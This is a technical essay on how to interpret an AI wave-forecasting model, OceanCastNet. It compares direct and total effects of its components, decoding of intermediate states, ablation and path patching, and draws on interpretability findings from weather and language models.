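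After this first step, every block lowered the loss except the last block of Aurora's first stage, which raised it slightly in all 48 forecasts. That block's output goes to the next stage and, through skip connections, to the end of the processor. Its update may help those later calculations but make an immediate forecast worse. The loss could also rise because the state is slightly harder to decode at a change of stage.

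Variables improved in a similar order across the models. Geopotential and sea-level pressure were already accurate in the early layers, whereas specific humidity (the mass of water vapour in a given mass of air) improved most in the later layers. A component that works mainly on humidity could therefore appear to do nothing in an analysis of pressure alone.

### Small updates at fine scales

To isolate the effect of one block, Beylich and colleagues subtracted the forecast decoded before it from the forecast decoded after it. In an example for 10 March 2020 over Europe and the North Atlantic, GraphCast's first blocks changed the 500 hPa geopotential by up to about 300 m²/s², or 31 metres of height. Late blocks changed it by about 40 m²/s², or 4 metres. The largest changes in the 10-metre east–west wind fell from about 4.7 m/s in the first blocks to 1.3 m/s in the late ones.

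The late changes were also finer in scale. The mean wavenumbers in the table are spectral centroids,

Σ ℓ P(ℓ) / Σ P(ℓ),

where ℓ is the wavenumber, which is higher for finer patterns, and P(ℓ) is the power of the change at that wavenumber. A wavenumber of 20 corresponds to a half-wavelength of about 1,000 km. For geopotential, GraphCast's centroid thus moved from a half-wavelength of about 1,500 km to one of about 280 km. The early blocks set the broad pattern, and later ones added detail. Along the fronts south of Greenland and Iceland, for instance, several blocks in succession strengthened an elongated change in the wind that had first appeared in an early block.

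The decoding method could produce part of this progression. A translator trained on squared error averages out whatever it cannot predict, and fine detail is usually the hardest to predict, so early decodings would tend to look smooth anyway. But in *The physics of AI weather models*, Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) also found that GraphCast and Aurora make large-scale changes in early layers and smaller-scale ones later. In workshop slides with the same title, Craig and colleagues report measuring the scale directly in the latent space for three versions of GraphCast, so a translator's smoothing cannot explain that result.

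Craig and colleagues hypothesise that the latent state moves towards the minimum of a learned quantity resembling free energy, and that the updates shrink as it gets close. Beylich and colleagues offer a simpler explanation: most of the atmosphere's variance is at large scales, so correcting those first reduces the loss fastest. Both accounts fit the GraphCast results. In ArchesWeather, however, the last four blocks, where the model combines its coarse and fine streams, make large changes and reduce the loss strongly.

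A small update late in a network may correct fine-scale detail in the forecast. If broad patterns account for 99% of a field's variance and fronts for 1%, a block that supplies the fronts perfectly has a variance share of only 1%. An analyst can avoid this bias toward broad patterns by splitting both the block's contribution and the forecast into wavenumber bands and computing a share within each band. In a wave forecast, the fine-scale bands would include the edges of storms and the sheltered water behind islands.

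### Readable information and used information

A translator shows what an analyst could read from the latent state at a given depth, not what the later blocks use. For example, waves usually change only moderately in six hours, so a translator could turn a stored copy of the current wave height into a good forecast even if every later block used a different copy. This is a serious concern in OceanCastNet because all eight groups receive their strongest encoder connections from the current wave height.

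A translator can also miss information that later blocks use. Suppose the east–west wind is −10, 0 or 10 m/s, each equally often, and a later block needs its square, which is 100, 0 or 100. A translator's best prediction from the wind is the average of the squares, about 67, in every case, because positive and negative winds cancel in a linear fit. The decoded result would show no effect of the wind, even though the latent state contained everything the block needed.

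Belrose and colleagues tested whether their translators relied on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions that mattered most to the tuned lens, replaced the latent state's value along each with its average, and measured how much the full model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, influence on the lens and influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. But even the directions with the least influence on the lens had some effect on the model. Beylich and colleagues did not run a comparable test on the weather models, and they note in their workshop slides that the method gives no direct access to interpretable latent features. Establishing what a later component uses from an earlier one requires intervening on the path between them.

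### Consequences for OceanCastNet

Zhang and colleagues do not describe a translator. They justify using the final decoder at every depth by saying that it is linear. Linearity makes contributions additive, but it does not ensure that features keep the same directions from block to block. Only the last column of their chart of shares by block, which comes from h(12), therefore reliably describes the forecast. The other eleven columns show what the decoder would take directly from each state, not how far the groups' computation of the forecast has progressed.

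The modest final shares of Groups 1 and 3 therefore still hold, subject to the uncertainties about the even share and the formula, as does Group 4's final 17.5% of wave height. But drift casts doubt on how the shares develop over depth. Group 4's rise from 15.7% could mean that it accumulates more of the forecast, or that its features gradually align with the directions the decoder uses. Group 3's share may be flat because the values present before block 0 outweigh the later updates in the decoded result. It may also be flat because the decoder extracts little from the early states. That could give all the groups similar shares, because normalisation forces the eight shares to add up to 100% even when the decoded maps mean nothing.

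The decoded positional embedding has the same weakness, since it enters the network before the first block. Coastlines and islands in the decoded wave-height map are good evidence that the embedding contains them, because the decoder is very unlikely to produce them by accident. A feature's absence from a decoded map is much weaker evidence that the embedding lacks it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that coastlines are the main fixed influence on wave period because the wave-period map shows sharp coasts but no small islands. However, the embedding might contain the effects of islands on wave period in a form that the decoder can't read until later blocks transform it.

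Several other results do not depend on decoding an intermediate state. The map of feature 324 and Group 3's contribution in the experiment with uniform winds both came from the final block. Other results came from removing a group and running the rest of the network.

Fitting translators to OceanCastNet would be easier than for the weather models, because its latent state keeps the same size throughout. A year of six-hourly forecasts gives about 5 million latent vectors, one for each patch and time, for fitting a 768 by 768 matrix at each depth. Because the decoder is linear, decoding the best least-squares estimate of h(12) also gives the best least-squares estimate of the forecast, so the analyst need not choose between a latent and a physical target.

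The translated contribution of group g at depth i is then

W T_i,g h_g(i),

where T_i,g consists of the 96 columns of T_i that act on that group. These columns can send the group's information to any slot, so the result includes what the decoder could obtain from the group after a change of direction. The constant W b_i belongs to no group and should be reported separately. If several groups hold nearly the same information, the fit can divide the credit among them in many almost equally good ways, and the analyst should refit on different years to see whether the shares are stable. Because stored copies of the current waves would otherwise dominate the result, the target should be the predicted change in wave height over the six hours rather than the height itself.

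## Possible explanations and what each predicts

Even after these checks, a component may still compute a great deal while the decoder takes little of the forecast from it. Zhang and colleagues explain Group 3 by saying that it passes its result to other groups. But the component could also matter only in rare conditions, do the same work as a backup, or do nothing useful. A toy model with a few numbers is enough to work out what each explanation predicts.

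### A toy wave model

At one place on the ocean, the wind blows at u = 17 m/s, and six hours ago the waves were h = 2 metres high. Component B computes how far the wind exceeds 7 m/s:

b = max(0, u − 7) = 10.

Component A holds a second number, a, and the decoder produces the forecast height y. B is equally active in all five variants below, which differ only in what happens to b afterwards.

1. **B feeds A.** A uses b to compute a = h + 0.4b = 6, and the decoder computes y = a + 0.05b = 6.5. If b is zero, both a and y fall to 2. The loss is 4.5 metres, of which only 0.5 is direct.
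2. **B matters only in storms.** A merely stores the earlier height, a = h = 2, and the decoder computes y = a + 0.45b = 6.5. The whole loss of 4.5 metres is direct, but b is zero wherever the wind is below 7 m/s.
3. **B has a backup.** Component C computes the same number from the wind, c = b = 10, and A uses the larger of the two: a = h + 0.4 max(b, c) = 6. The decoder again computes y = a + 0.05b = 6.5. Removing B costs only 0.5 metres because A can still use c, whereas removing both costs 4.5.
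4. **Nothing reads B.** The forecast is y = a = h = 2 with or without b.
5. **A later component cancels B.** The forecast is y = h + 0.45b − 0.40b = 2.5. The decoder takes 4.5 metres from B, but a later component reads b and subtracts 4 metres. Without b it has nothing to subtract, so the total loss is 0.5.

The table gives the effects as metres of wave height lost when b is set to zero.

| Variant | Direct effect | Total effect | Deciding test |
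|---|---|---|---|
| B feeds A | 0.5 | 4.5 | Remove B but hold A at its original value. The loss shrinks to 0.5. |
| B matters only in storms | 4.5 | 4.5 | Compute B's share separately for calm and stormy places. It is 0% and 69%. |
| B has a backup | 0.5 | 0.5 | Remove B and C together. The loss grows to 4.5. |
| Nothing reads B | 0 | 0 | Remove B together with any suspected backups, in many conditions, and check every output. Nothing changes. |
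| A later component cancels B | 4.5 | 0.5 | Remove B but hold the later component at its original value. The loss grows to 4.5. |

Removing B in the storm lowers the forecast from 6.5 to 2 metres both when B feeds A and when B matters only in storms, so ablation alone cannot distinguish these two explanations. Repeating the ablation at other wind speeds does not help, because removing B lowers the forecast by a total of 0.45b in both cases at every wind speed.

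The analyst also has to measure the direct effect. If B feeds A, B's share of the forecast is 0.05b / (h + 0.45b), which is 8% at 17 m/s and below 11.2% at any wind speed. If B matters only in storms, its share at 17 m/s is 4.5/6.5, or 69%.

Averaging can hide that 69%. If one cell in ten has this storm and the other nine are calm with 2-metre waves, B contributes 0.45 metres on average to a mean height of 2.45 metres, or 18%. Averaging the shares from each cell gives only 7%. An analyst who sees only the average could easily conclude that B must act through other components.

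The problem arises for OceanCastNet too. Removing Group 3 eliminated waves above 4 metres from its ten-day forecasts, and Zhang and colleagues took this as confirmation that the group calculates wind-sea for other groups to use. The result is good evidence that something uses Group 3's output, but the forecasts would lose the same waves if Group 3 supplied them directly.

### Results that other components use

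The best-documented cases of one component working through another come from language models, mostly from their attention heads. An attention head copies information from one word's position in the text to another's. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands a drink to someone. The right next word is "Mary". Three heads in the late layers copy the right name to the output. Four heads in earlier layers have little direct effect on the output but steer the late heads away from the repeated name, "John". The late heads correspond to A in the toy model and the earlier ones to B.

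A year later, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, found a similar case in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. The 45 attention heads and MLPs with the largest direct effects, out of more than 5,000, supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. They then measured the total effect of each of these 45. Head 18 in layer 24 had a small direct effect but a very large total effect, because it collects information from the text of the right answer, and later heads use that information to choose the letter.

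They measured total effects only for those 45 components, so this ranking could not have revealed a head with a large total effect and almost no direct effect. Anyone looking for components like those in Group 3 should therefore measure the total effect of every component, not just those with large direct contributions.

### Constants that other components need

A component may also supply other components with a constant. Suppose b is always 10, so B carries no information about the weather, and A computes a = h + 0.4b − 4, which equals h. Replacing b with its average changes nothing, but replacing it with zero gives a wave height of −2 metres. If zeroing a component harms the forecast far more than replacing it with its average, the rest of the network probably depends on it as a constant.

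*VISIT* (2023) described neurons in a language model that were always active and had exceptionally large weights, but promoted no particular topic in the output. They might be an early example of components that add a fixed bias. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provided a clearer example. It reported a few activations that were much larger than the rest, in some cases by a factor of 100,000. In LLaMA2-7B, these occur in only two feature dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on the input, but the models don't work without them. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), they act as a bias because later attention concentrates on the tokens that carry them, and those tokens make nearly the same contribution to every receiving token.

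Work from 2026 has focused on where these values come from. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), they appear abruptly in one layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces how normalisation turns the affected tokens into sparse, nearly constant vectors, which then attract attention in later layers. It also confirms that the huge values occur only in intermediate layers, so an analyst who decoded only the final latent state would miss them. Their origin is still disputed. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an explanation published earlier that year holds for only a few models, and proposes that the value of a single channel triggers the large activations.

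Zhang and colleagues removed groups by setting them to zero, so some of the damage they observed could come from the loss of a constant.

### Effects through normalisation

A component can change the output by adding to a part of the latent state that the decoder does not use, if the state is normalised before decoding. Suppose the latent state is (3, 0), a normalisation step divides it by its length, and the decoder outputs only the first number. The output is 3/3 = 1. If a component adds 4 to the second number, the length becomes 5 and the output falls to 3/5 = 0.6.

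*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes the first known example, a neuron in the last layer of a medium-sized GPT-2 model. It had the 15th-largest weights of all the neurons but the least varied direct effect on the scores of the possible next words, and no later layer could use its output. Increasing its activation enlarged the latent state, and normalisation then shrank everything else, so the model's predictions became less certain without the ranking of the words changing much. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found more of these "entropy neurons" by searching for large weights with little direct effect. The search looked for large weights because training penalises them, so those that remain large are probably important.

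Two later findings weaken that argument. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that the entropy neurons of Llama-3-8B have smaller weights than its other neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that when GPT-2 models were fine-tuned to work without normalisation, the entropy neurons kept their large weights, but removing these neurons now changed almost nothing. Fine-tuning may not have lasted long enough to shrink the weights. Because a component can keep large weights after it stops being useful, we should be cautious about inferring Group 3's importance from its filters.

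A component can affect the output indirectly by changing the scale factors of later normalisation steps. In OceanCastNet, this can happen only before the last block finishes, provided no normalisation step precedes the decoder. An analyst can test for this effect by removing a group of components while holding those scale factors at their original values. If accuracy then falls less than it does when the scale factors can change, the difference came through normalisation.

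### Contributions confined to rare conditions

GPT-2 small also contains a component that matters mostly in a small fraction of cases. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) analysed head 7 in layer 10, which lowers the score of a word when earlier layers predict it and it already appears in the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again. The head lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. Half of the head's benefit came from 5% of the predictions, and about 80% of a sample from that 5% were cases of this copy suppression. Most of the head's effect went directly to the output, as in the toy variant where B matters only in storms.

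OceanCastNet's results suggest that this explanation is at least partly right for Group 3. The strongest values in the map decoded from the group alone are almost all in the storm tracks of the Southern Ocean, the North Pacific and the North Atlantic. In the experiment with uniform winds, the group's contribution to wave height, measured after the last block, peaked at over 35%. Its average share of 13% may therefore combine a large direct contribution in strong winds with a small one elsewhere. If so, the contradiction that a hand-over would need to explain is smaller.

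### Backups and unused results

When Wang and colleagues removed all three heads that copy the name, the score difference between the right and the wrong name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. These backup heads are hard to spot in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that they rank low when researchers remove heads one at a time, but near the top once the three main heads have been removed.

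A single ablation can't distinguish an unused result from a backed-up one, since removing either does little or no harm to the forecast. OceanCastNet has plenty of room for unused results because its decoder turns 768 features into 192 numbers, so at least 576 independent directions in the final latent state have no effect on the forecast. Wave height accounts for only 64 of the 192 numbers, so at least 32 of the 96 directions in any one group have no direct effect on it. Blocks can still use what lies in such directions earlier in the network, but anything left there after block 11 is lost.

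There is good evidence that networks hold information they don't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes networks trained on nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A linear readout could recover three quantities from the latent state: the number of open brackets, the distance back to the matching bracket, and the type of the most recent open bracket. Removing the directions that encoded the first two had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the attention link to the matching bracket made performance collapse.

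*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Linear readouts recovered many facts about the puzzle, but removing the directions they used did about as little harm as removing random ones. Replacing the whole latent state had a much stronger effect, so the network depended on that state, but not especially on the directions that were easiest to decode. Neither experiment proves that the information was useless, because a copy could have survived in other directions.

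A component may also contribute little because it computes its result too late for the network to use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision networks that count objects in an image and give the answer from a single summary token. In the last layers, the tokens covering the objects contained an accurate count, but changing them did not affect the answer, apparently because attention no longer carried their contents to the summary token. In the middle layers, the count was hard to decode from the same tokens, yet changing them did alter the answer. OceanCastNet decodes every patch, so a result computed late in any patch can still reach the output.

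### Cancellation by later components

When a later component cancels B, a large direct effect hides a small total effect, which is the reverse of the puzzle about Group 3. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, documented a case in a language model with four layers. They tracked how much of one early head's output was still present in the latent state at each depth, using the ratio

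(s · o) / ‖o‖²,

where s is the latent state and o is the head's output. The ratio is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it has gone.

The ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, but attention in the third layer reduced it to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads produced outputs that opposed the early head's output, and together they removed about 91% of it. When the researchers removed the early head's output from the input to these six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were responding to that output.

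This made the early head's direct contribution misleading. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicted "bottom", and direct decoding showed the early head apparently helping. When the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, the apparent help was just as large, so it could not have come from the sentence about the cupboard. They studied one head in one small model. They suggested that networks may erase old results to free space in the latent state.

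Later work found components that oppose each other in much larger models. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), most layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B tend to erase what is in the latent state. Around the middle, the effect changes abruptly, and layers begin to strengthen it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes adjacent layers that systematically write opposing vectors, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. It proposes that one layer writes candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones.

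*Closed Gates Leak* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between adjacent layers' updates in five of seven model families. If the two updates are equal in size, the second removes about a fifth of the first, far less than the 91% in the four-layer model. This finding also weakens the case for interpreting the removal as rejection, because the next layer tends to oppose most of what the previous one adds, whether or not the model rejects it. The finding concerns gated MLPs, in which one set of values multiplies another. OceanCastNet's channel MLP is a plain two-layer network, so its layers may not oppose each other in the same way.

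Cancellation could still explain Group 3's figures, because Zhang and colleagues decoded what was left in the group's slot at the end. Suppose Group 3's filter adds 0.45b to its slot and a later channel MLP subtracts 0.40b from it. That leaves only 0.05b to decode, or half a metre. The group looks active but contributes little, even though no other group has used its result. Separating the slot's contents by the component that wrote them would reveal the two opposing terms.

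Cancellation is also easy to confuse with a backup, since removing B changes the forecast by 0.5 metres in both toy variants. However, a cancelling component already has a negative contribution in the intact model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of the apparent repair after an ablation comes from such components, which no longer have the removed component's contribution to cancel. In the task with Mary and John, all seven heads that followed the paper's predicted pattern were cancelling components.

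### Explanations outside the toy model

The mismatch may be a measurement artefact, like the one that made direct decoding fail in many layers of the language models BLOOM and OPT. If so, it should disappear when the analyst uses another reasonable measure of activity or contribution. The total effect is a useful alternative because it compares two final forecasts without decoding intermediate states.

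Another possibility is that the component affects an output the analyst did not examine. Lieberum and colleagues scored components by how much they favoured the right letter over the other three. They also found several components that make the model answer with a letter at all, which this score misses.

Group 1 in OceanCastNet may be a similar case. Removing it raised the predicted wave height slightly but lengthened the predicted wave period considerably. Its share of the period is only 11.0%, so the effect might pass through other groups. The effect could also be direct, because the share is unsigned and removing a negative term would lengthen the period. The group's signed contribution in seconds would show whether its own term is negative and large enough to explain the change.

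Finally, a small effect can build up over a rollout. An error of 0.05 metres per pass grows to 2 metres over the 40 passes of a ten-day forecast if nothing damps it. If half of the accumulated error disappears at each pass, it levels off at 0.1 metres. Group 1 could be an example of build-up too, since the wave period drifted far from its normal range in ten-day forecasts without the group. Comparing the loss after one pass with the loss after many would test for this.

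### Several explanations at once

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Suppose B feeds A in the toy model, but C is a partial backup that computes only c = 5. Removing B then lowers a from 6 to 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 4, and the forecast from 6.5 to 4. B's direct contribution accounts for 0.5 metres of this 2.5-metre drop, and its effect through A accounts for the other 2. The backup prevents a further 2-metre drop, which appears only when the analyst removes C as well. Because b is zero in calm weather, these effects occur only in storms.

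Real networks show similar mixtures. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studies damage to a language model's retrieval heads, which fetch an answer from earlier in the text. It divides the compensation that follows into three parts: suppressing heads suppress less, other components contribute more, and the final normalisation changes. When ten retrieval heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the compensation was 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from other components and 0.46 from reduced suppression and normalisation together. The balance depended on the amount of damage, and with twenty or more heads removed, other components contributed at least twice as much as reduced suppression. Compensation also occurred in Pythia-410M when the heads stayed active but their weights were rounded to four bits, so it does not require complete removal.

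A mixture is quite plausible for Group 3, which could add some of the storm wave height directly to the forecast and also pass a calculation to Group 4. The analyst therefore has to estimate how many metres of wave height Group 3 contributes by each route, which requires altering what it passes to one receiver at a time.

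## Tracing which other components use the output

Removing Group 3 from OceanCastNet cuts every route by which the group affects the forecast: its direct route to the decoder, its routes to other groups, and its influence on its own later blocks. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize only that other groups use Group 3's calculation of wind-sea growth, which concerns the second of these. Path patching tests such routes separately. The analyst alters what one component (the sender) passes to another (the receiver), leaves every other route unchanged, and measures the effect on the output. In the toy model where B feeds A, altering b only in A's input lowers the predicted wave height by 4 metres, while altering it only in the decoder's input lowers it by 0.5 metres.

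Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their study of GPT-2 small. The method works on any network whose internal values an analyst can record and overwrite, but some of their choices must be changed for OceanCastNet.

### The procedure

The method compares two inputs that differ only in the factor being studied. For Group 3, the clean input is a real storm and the reference input is the same sea state with calm wind.

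1. **Choose the inputs.** Keep the six wave channels as they are, and replace the six wind channels with a light wind.
2. **Store the activations.** Run the model on both inputs and record what every Fourier filter and every channel MLP adds to each group.
3. **Measure the total effect.** Run the clean input again with Group 3's filter updates replaced by those from the reference run, and recompute everything after them.
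4. **Measure the direct effect.** Make the same replacement only in the sum that the decoder reads.
5. **Alter one route.** Choose a receiver, such as what the channel MLP in block 10 adds to Group 4. Give that MLP an input in which Group 3's updates have their reference values, hold every other component at its clean value, and record what the receiver now adds.
6. **Follow the change to the output.** Run the clean input once more, insert the receiver's new value, and recompute everything after it. The change in the forecast is the effect of this route.
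7. **Repeat steps 5 and 6 for the other receivers.**

The calm-wind input has to be plausible. High waves occur in light wind because swell persists after the wind drops, but steep young waves with no wind would be odd. A uniform wind of about 5 m/s is probably safer than zero, and it should still suppress the supposed calculation, because Zhang and colleagues found that Group 3 contributes almost nothing to wave height below 7.5 m/s.

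The reference must also change the output enough. *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) studied a network that reads numerical data and writes a formula to fit them. In one test, the activations of the whole encoder were replaced with values from formulas that had a cosine in place of a sine. The network still ranked sine among its three likeliest operators in 70% of cases, so this reference could not be used to identify which components produce a sine. A wave model carries a similar risk because a high sea may take longer than six hours to die down, so the calm-wind forecast could still resemble the storm forecast. The analyst should report the difference between the two forecasts first, since the effect of any single route means little without it.

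Steps 4 and 5 are simple because each block adds its update to the latent state. Let u_i be what Group 3's filter adds in block i on the clean input, and u_i′ what it adds on the reference input. The decoder is linear, so the direct effect needs no further run:

direct effect = W_3 × the sum, over all blocks i, of (u_i′ − u_i).

For a receiver in block j, let z be the clean input to the channel MLP before any normalisation. The altered input is

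z′ = z + the sum, over blocks i = 0 to j, of (u_i′ − u_i),

where the changes apply only to Group 3's 96 positions. Lieberum and colleagues used the same substitution in Chinchilla.

In step 5, Wang and colleagues held the attention heads at their clean values but recomputed the MLPs, so they counted a route through an MLP as direct. This suited their study of attention heads. In OceanCastNet, however, the groups exchange information through the channel MLPs, so the same choice would count every transfer from Group 3 as part of its direct effect. The channel MLPs, except the receiver, must therefore also keep their clean values.

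The analyst should use only Group 3's filter updates as the sender, because the group's slot also holds wind information straight from the encoder, which another group could use to calculate the wave growth itself. If the filter adds its input back to its result, as in NVIDIA's code, the analyst should replace only the part that uses the weights. Repeating the test with the slot's starting values as the sender then shows how much the other groups depend on unprocessed input.

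### Normalisation layers

If OceanCastNet normalises the latent state before each stage, part of a route's effect may come only from the rescaling. The analyst can measure that part by testing each route twice, once with the normalisation recomputed and once with its mean and scale held at their values from the clean run.

A Fourier filter uses only its own group's features, so with the normalisation held fixed, altering Group 3 in the input to another group's filter must not change that filter's output. If it does, the patching code contains an error.

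Lieberum and colleagues held the final scale fixed when they calculated direct effects. They found that altering one component barely changed this scale, because Chinchilla's last layers largely determine it, but warned that the approximation could fail for components in those layers. The approximation is also riskier in OceanCastNet, because Group 3 occupies an eighth of the latent state, whereas Lieberum and colleagues altered one of more than 5,000 components.

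### The choice of output measure

Storms cover a small part of the ocean, so the global mean wave height would dilute Group 3's expected effect. A better measure is the mean change in wave height, in metres, where the wind in the clean input exceeds a threshold such as 15 m/s.

That figure could still include a change that happens everywhere. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) dealt with a similar problem in multiple-choice questions by subtracting the mean change over all four options from the change in the right answer's score. For waves, the analyst can subtract the mean change outside the storms. If altering a route lowers the forecast wave height by 0.8 metres in storms and by 0.3 metres elsewhere, 0.5 metres is specific to storms.

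Forecast error shows whether a route improves the forecast, but it is a poor measure of how much the route affects it. Suppose the clean forecast is 0.3 metres too high and altering a route lowers it by 0.5 metres. The forecast is now 0.2 metres too low, so the error has shrunk by only 0.1 metres even though the forecast changed by 0.5 metres. Maps of the change are also worth keeping, because a route might raise the waves on one side of a storm and lower them on the other.

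van Breda and Acar give an example of how much the measure can matter. They looked for the components that their network needs to write a logarithm. A set of 47 passed when they judged it by the logarithm's score. But with only those 47 intact, the network never ranked the logarithm first, whereas the full network did so in 31% of cases.

### Effects that do not add up

The effects of altering each route separately sum to the effect of altering them together only if the later calculations are linear. Suppose Group 3 passes the value 10 to two receivers, and a later block adds 0.4 times the larger of the two, which is 4 metres. Altering either route alone changes nothing, but altering both removes the 4 metres. Suppose instead that the later block multiplies two received values of 2, which also gives 4 metres. Altering either route removes all 4 metres, so the separate effects sum to 8 metres,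 although altering both removes only 4.

The analyst can distinguish these cases by running the test in the other direction, starting from the calm-wind run and inserting the storm values along one route. Either route restores the full 4 metres if the later block takes the larger value, but neither restores anything if it multiplies. Researchers call the test noising when it starts from the clean run and denoising when it starts from the reference run. Wang and colleagues used noising for path patching. Lieberum and colleagues used denoising, and point out that it finds a set of components that separates the earlier part of the calculation from the later part, rather than every relevant component.

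Measuring components one at a time can fail badly when their effects combine in such ways. Van Breda and Acar used an evolutionary search to find a small set of encoder components that their network could use to write a sine without the rest. The search found 57, roughly half of the encoder. When they set all the other components to their averages, the network had sine among its top three choices in every test case, and when they set only the 57 to their averages, it never did. They then ranked the components by how much replacing each one alone changed the sine's score. Starting from a network with every component replaced, they restored the components in that order. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the network needed almost all the components restored to pass.

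They call this ranking "direct logit attribution", a name other researchers use for measuring a component's contribution through the decoder alone. But their version let the rest of the network respond to each replacement, so it measured a total effect and provides little evidence about direct contributions. Their result does show that the components with the largest individual effects do not necessarily form a working set, so routes from Group 3 need testing in combination as well as individually.

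### Direct and total effects in language models

To measure total effects in Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues inserted a component's activation from one question into a run on another, and recorded how far the model's scores moved towards the first question's answer. The total effect tracked the direct effect "only somewhat". One head's total effect far exceeded its direct effect. The two components with the largest direct effects, however, had much smaller total effects, which the researchers could not explain. They suspected that later components weaken scores that are too high, but mixing activations from two questions or fixing the normalisation could also have distorted the figures.

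A closer parallel to Group 3 comes from Poonia and Jain, who gave a language model a persona, such as "good student" or "Asian student", and asked it multiple-choice questions. Their main model was Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. For each of ten pairs of personas, they kept the questions that the model answered correctly as one persona and incorrectly as the other. They then inserted one component's activations from the correct run into the incorrect run.

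The first three MLP layers had a consistently high total effect across the ten pairs, but only MLP layers near the end of the network had any direct effect. The early layers therefore influenced the answer entirely through later components. Most of this influence began at the word that named the persona. Altering the first MLP layer at that word alone had nearly the same effect as altering it throughout the prompt.

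Poonia and Jain also looked for later components that use the MLP output. Several later attention heads focused strongly on words for race or colour, and this focus weakened significantly when the inserted MLP activations came from a persona such as "good student". The change evidently reaches those heads, but the experiment did not alter the routes to them separately, so it does not show how much of the effect on the answer passes through them. The effects would be smaller on ordinary questions. Over the whole question set, the average probability of the right answer differed by only 0.0027 between personas with positive and negative attributes.

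### Searching backwards from the wave forecast

OceanCastNet's 12 blocks form 66 pairs of an earlier and a later block. Each pair has 8 × 8 possible routes from one group to another or to itself, for a total of 8 × 8 × 66 = 4,224 routes. Within each block, the filters also feed the channel MLP that follows, which adds 12 × 64 = 768 routes. Testing all 4,992 routes on 100 storms would take about half a million partial runs, and most would probably show nothing of interest.

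Wang and colleagues avoided a similar problem by working backwards from the output. They first tested which of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads affect the output directly and found the three that copy the right name. They then tested which heads affect those three, and repeated the step for each new set of heads. As a reference, they used the same sentence with three unrelated names, and they averaged every result over more than 200 sentence pairs. Their final account covers 26 heads, which preserved 87% of the difference in score between the right and wrong names when they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages.

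Even this search missed part of the mechanism. When the researchers looked for weak points in the 26-head account, they found sets of heads whose removal affected it and the full model very differently. The gap was as large as 3.09, compared with an original score difference of 3.56.

A backward search in OceanCastNet could proceed as follows:

1. **Divide up the effect of the wind.** Sort the final contents of each of the 8 groups by writer, which gives 25 terms per group. Subtract the calm-wind value of each term from its storm value and decode the result. These 200 differences add up to the difference between the two forecasts, provided no normalisation precedes the decoder.
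2. **Find the largest terms.** If Group 3's own filter updates dominate, the group supplies the storm waves directly. If additions from channel MLPs to other groups dominate, those additions are the first receivers to examine.
3. **Find out what each receiver depends on.** Replace Group 3's filter updates in the input to that channel MLP, and decode the change in what it adds. Do the same for the other seven groups. This requires running only the MLP, because it works on one patch at a time.
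4. **Go back another step.** If a receiver depends mainly on what an earlier channel MLP added, treat that addition as the next receiver. Stop at a filter or the encoder.
5. **Test the strongest routes in the full model.** Alter them singly and together, and recompute the later blocks.
6. **Look for backups.** Block the strongest routes and repeat the search. Wang and colleagues found their eight backup heads in this way.

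The search might overlook Group 3 if the group passes small amounts to many receivers, but a forward test can rule that out. With Group 3 as the only sender, there are 8 × 78 = 624 routes, of which 546 lead to other groups. Altering all twelve of its filters at once reduces the tests to 96, one for each group in each block.

### Results that would confirm or refute the hypothesis

Suppose replacing Group 3's filter updates lowers the forecast wave height in storms by 2 metres in total. The table uses invented figures to show how an analyst could interpret further results.

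| Further result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The direct effect is 0.3 metres. When the other seven groups keep their clean values throughout, the loss shrinks from 2 metres to about 0.3. | Other groups use Group 3's result. This confirms the hypothesis. |
| The direct effect is 1.8 metres. | Group 3 supplies the storm waves itself. This refutes the hypothesis. |
| The direct effect is 0.3 metres, but the loss stays near 2 metres when the other seven groups keep their clean values. | Later blocks rework the result within Group 3, and no other group needs it. This also refutes the hypothesis. |
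| Nearly all of the loss through other groups disappears when the normalisation keeps its clean mean and scale. | Group 3 rescales the other groups but passes them no result. |

Intermediate results are likely, so the analyst should set a threshold before running the test. One option is to require that routes to other groups carry at least half of the total effect. A total effect close to zero could mean that a backup is compensating, and the analyst should rule that out before rejecting the hypothesis.

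The other seven groups need the same test. If each has an indirect effect about as large as Group 3's, then OceanCastNet routinely passes results between groups, and Group 3 has no special role.

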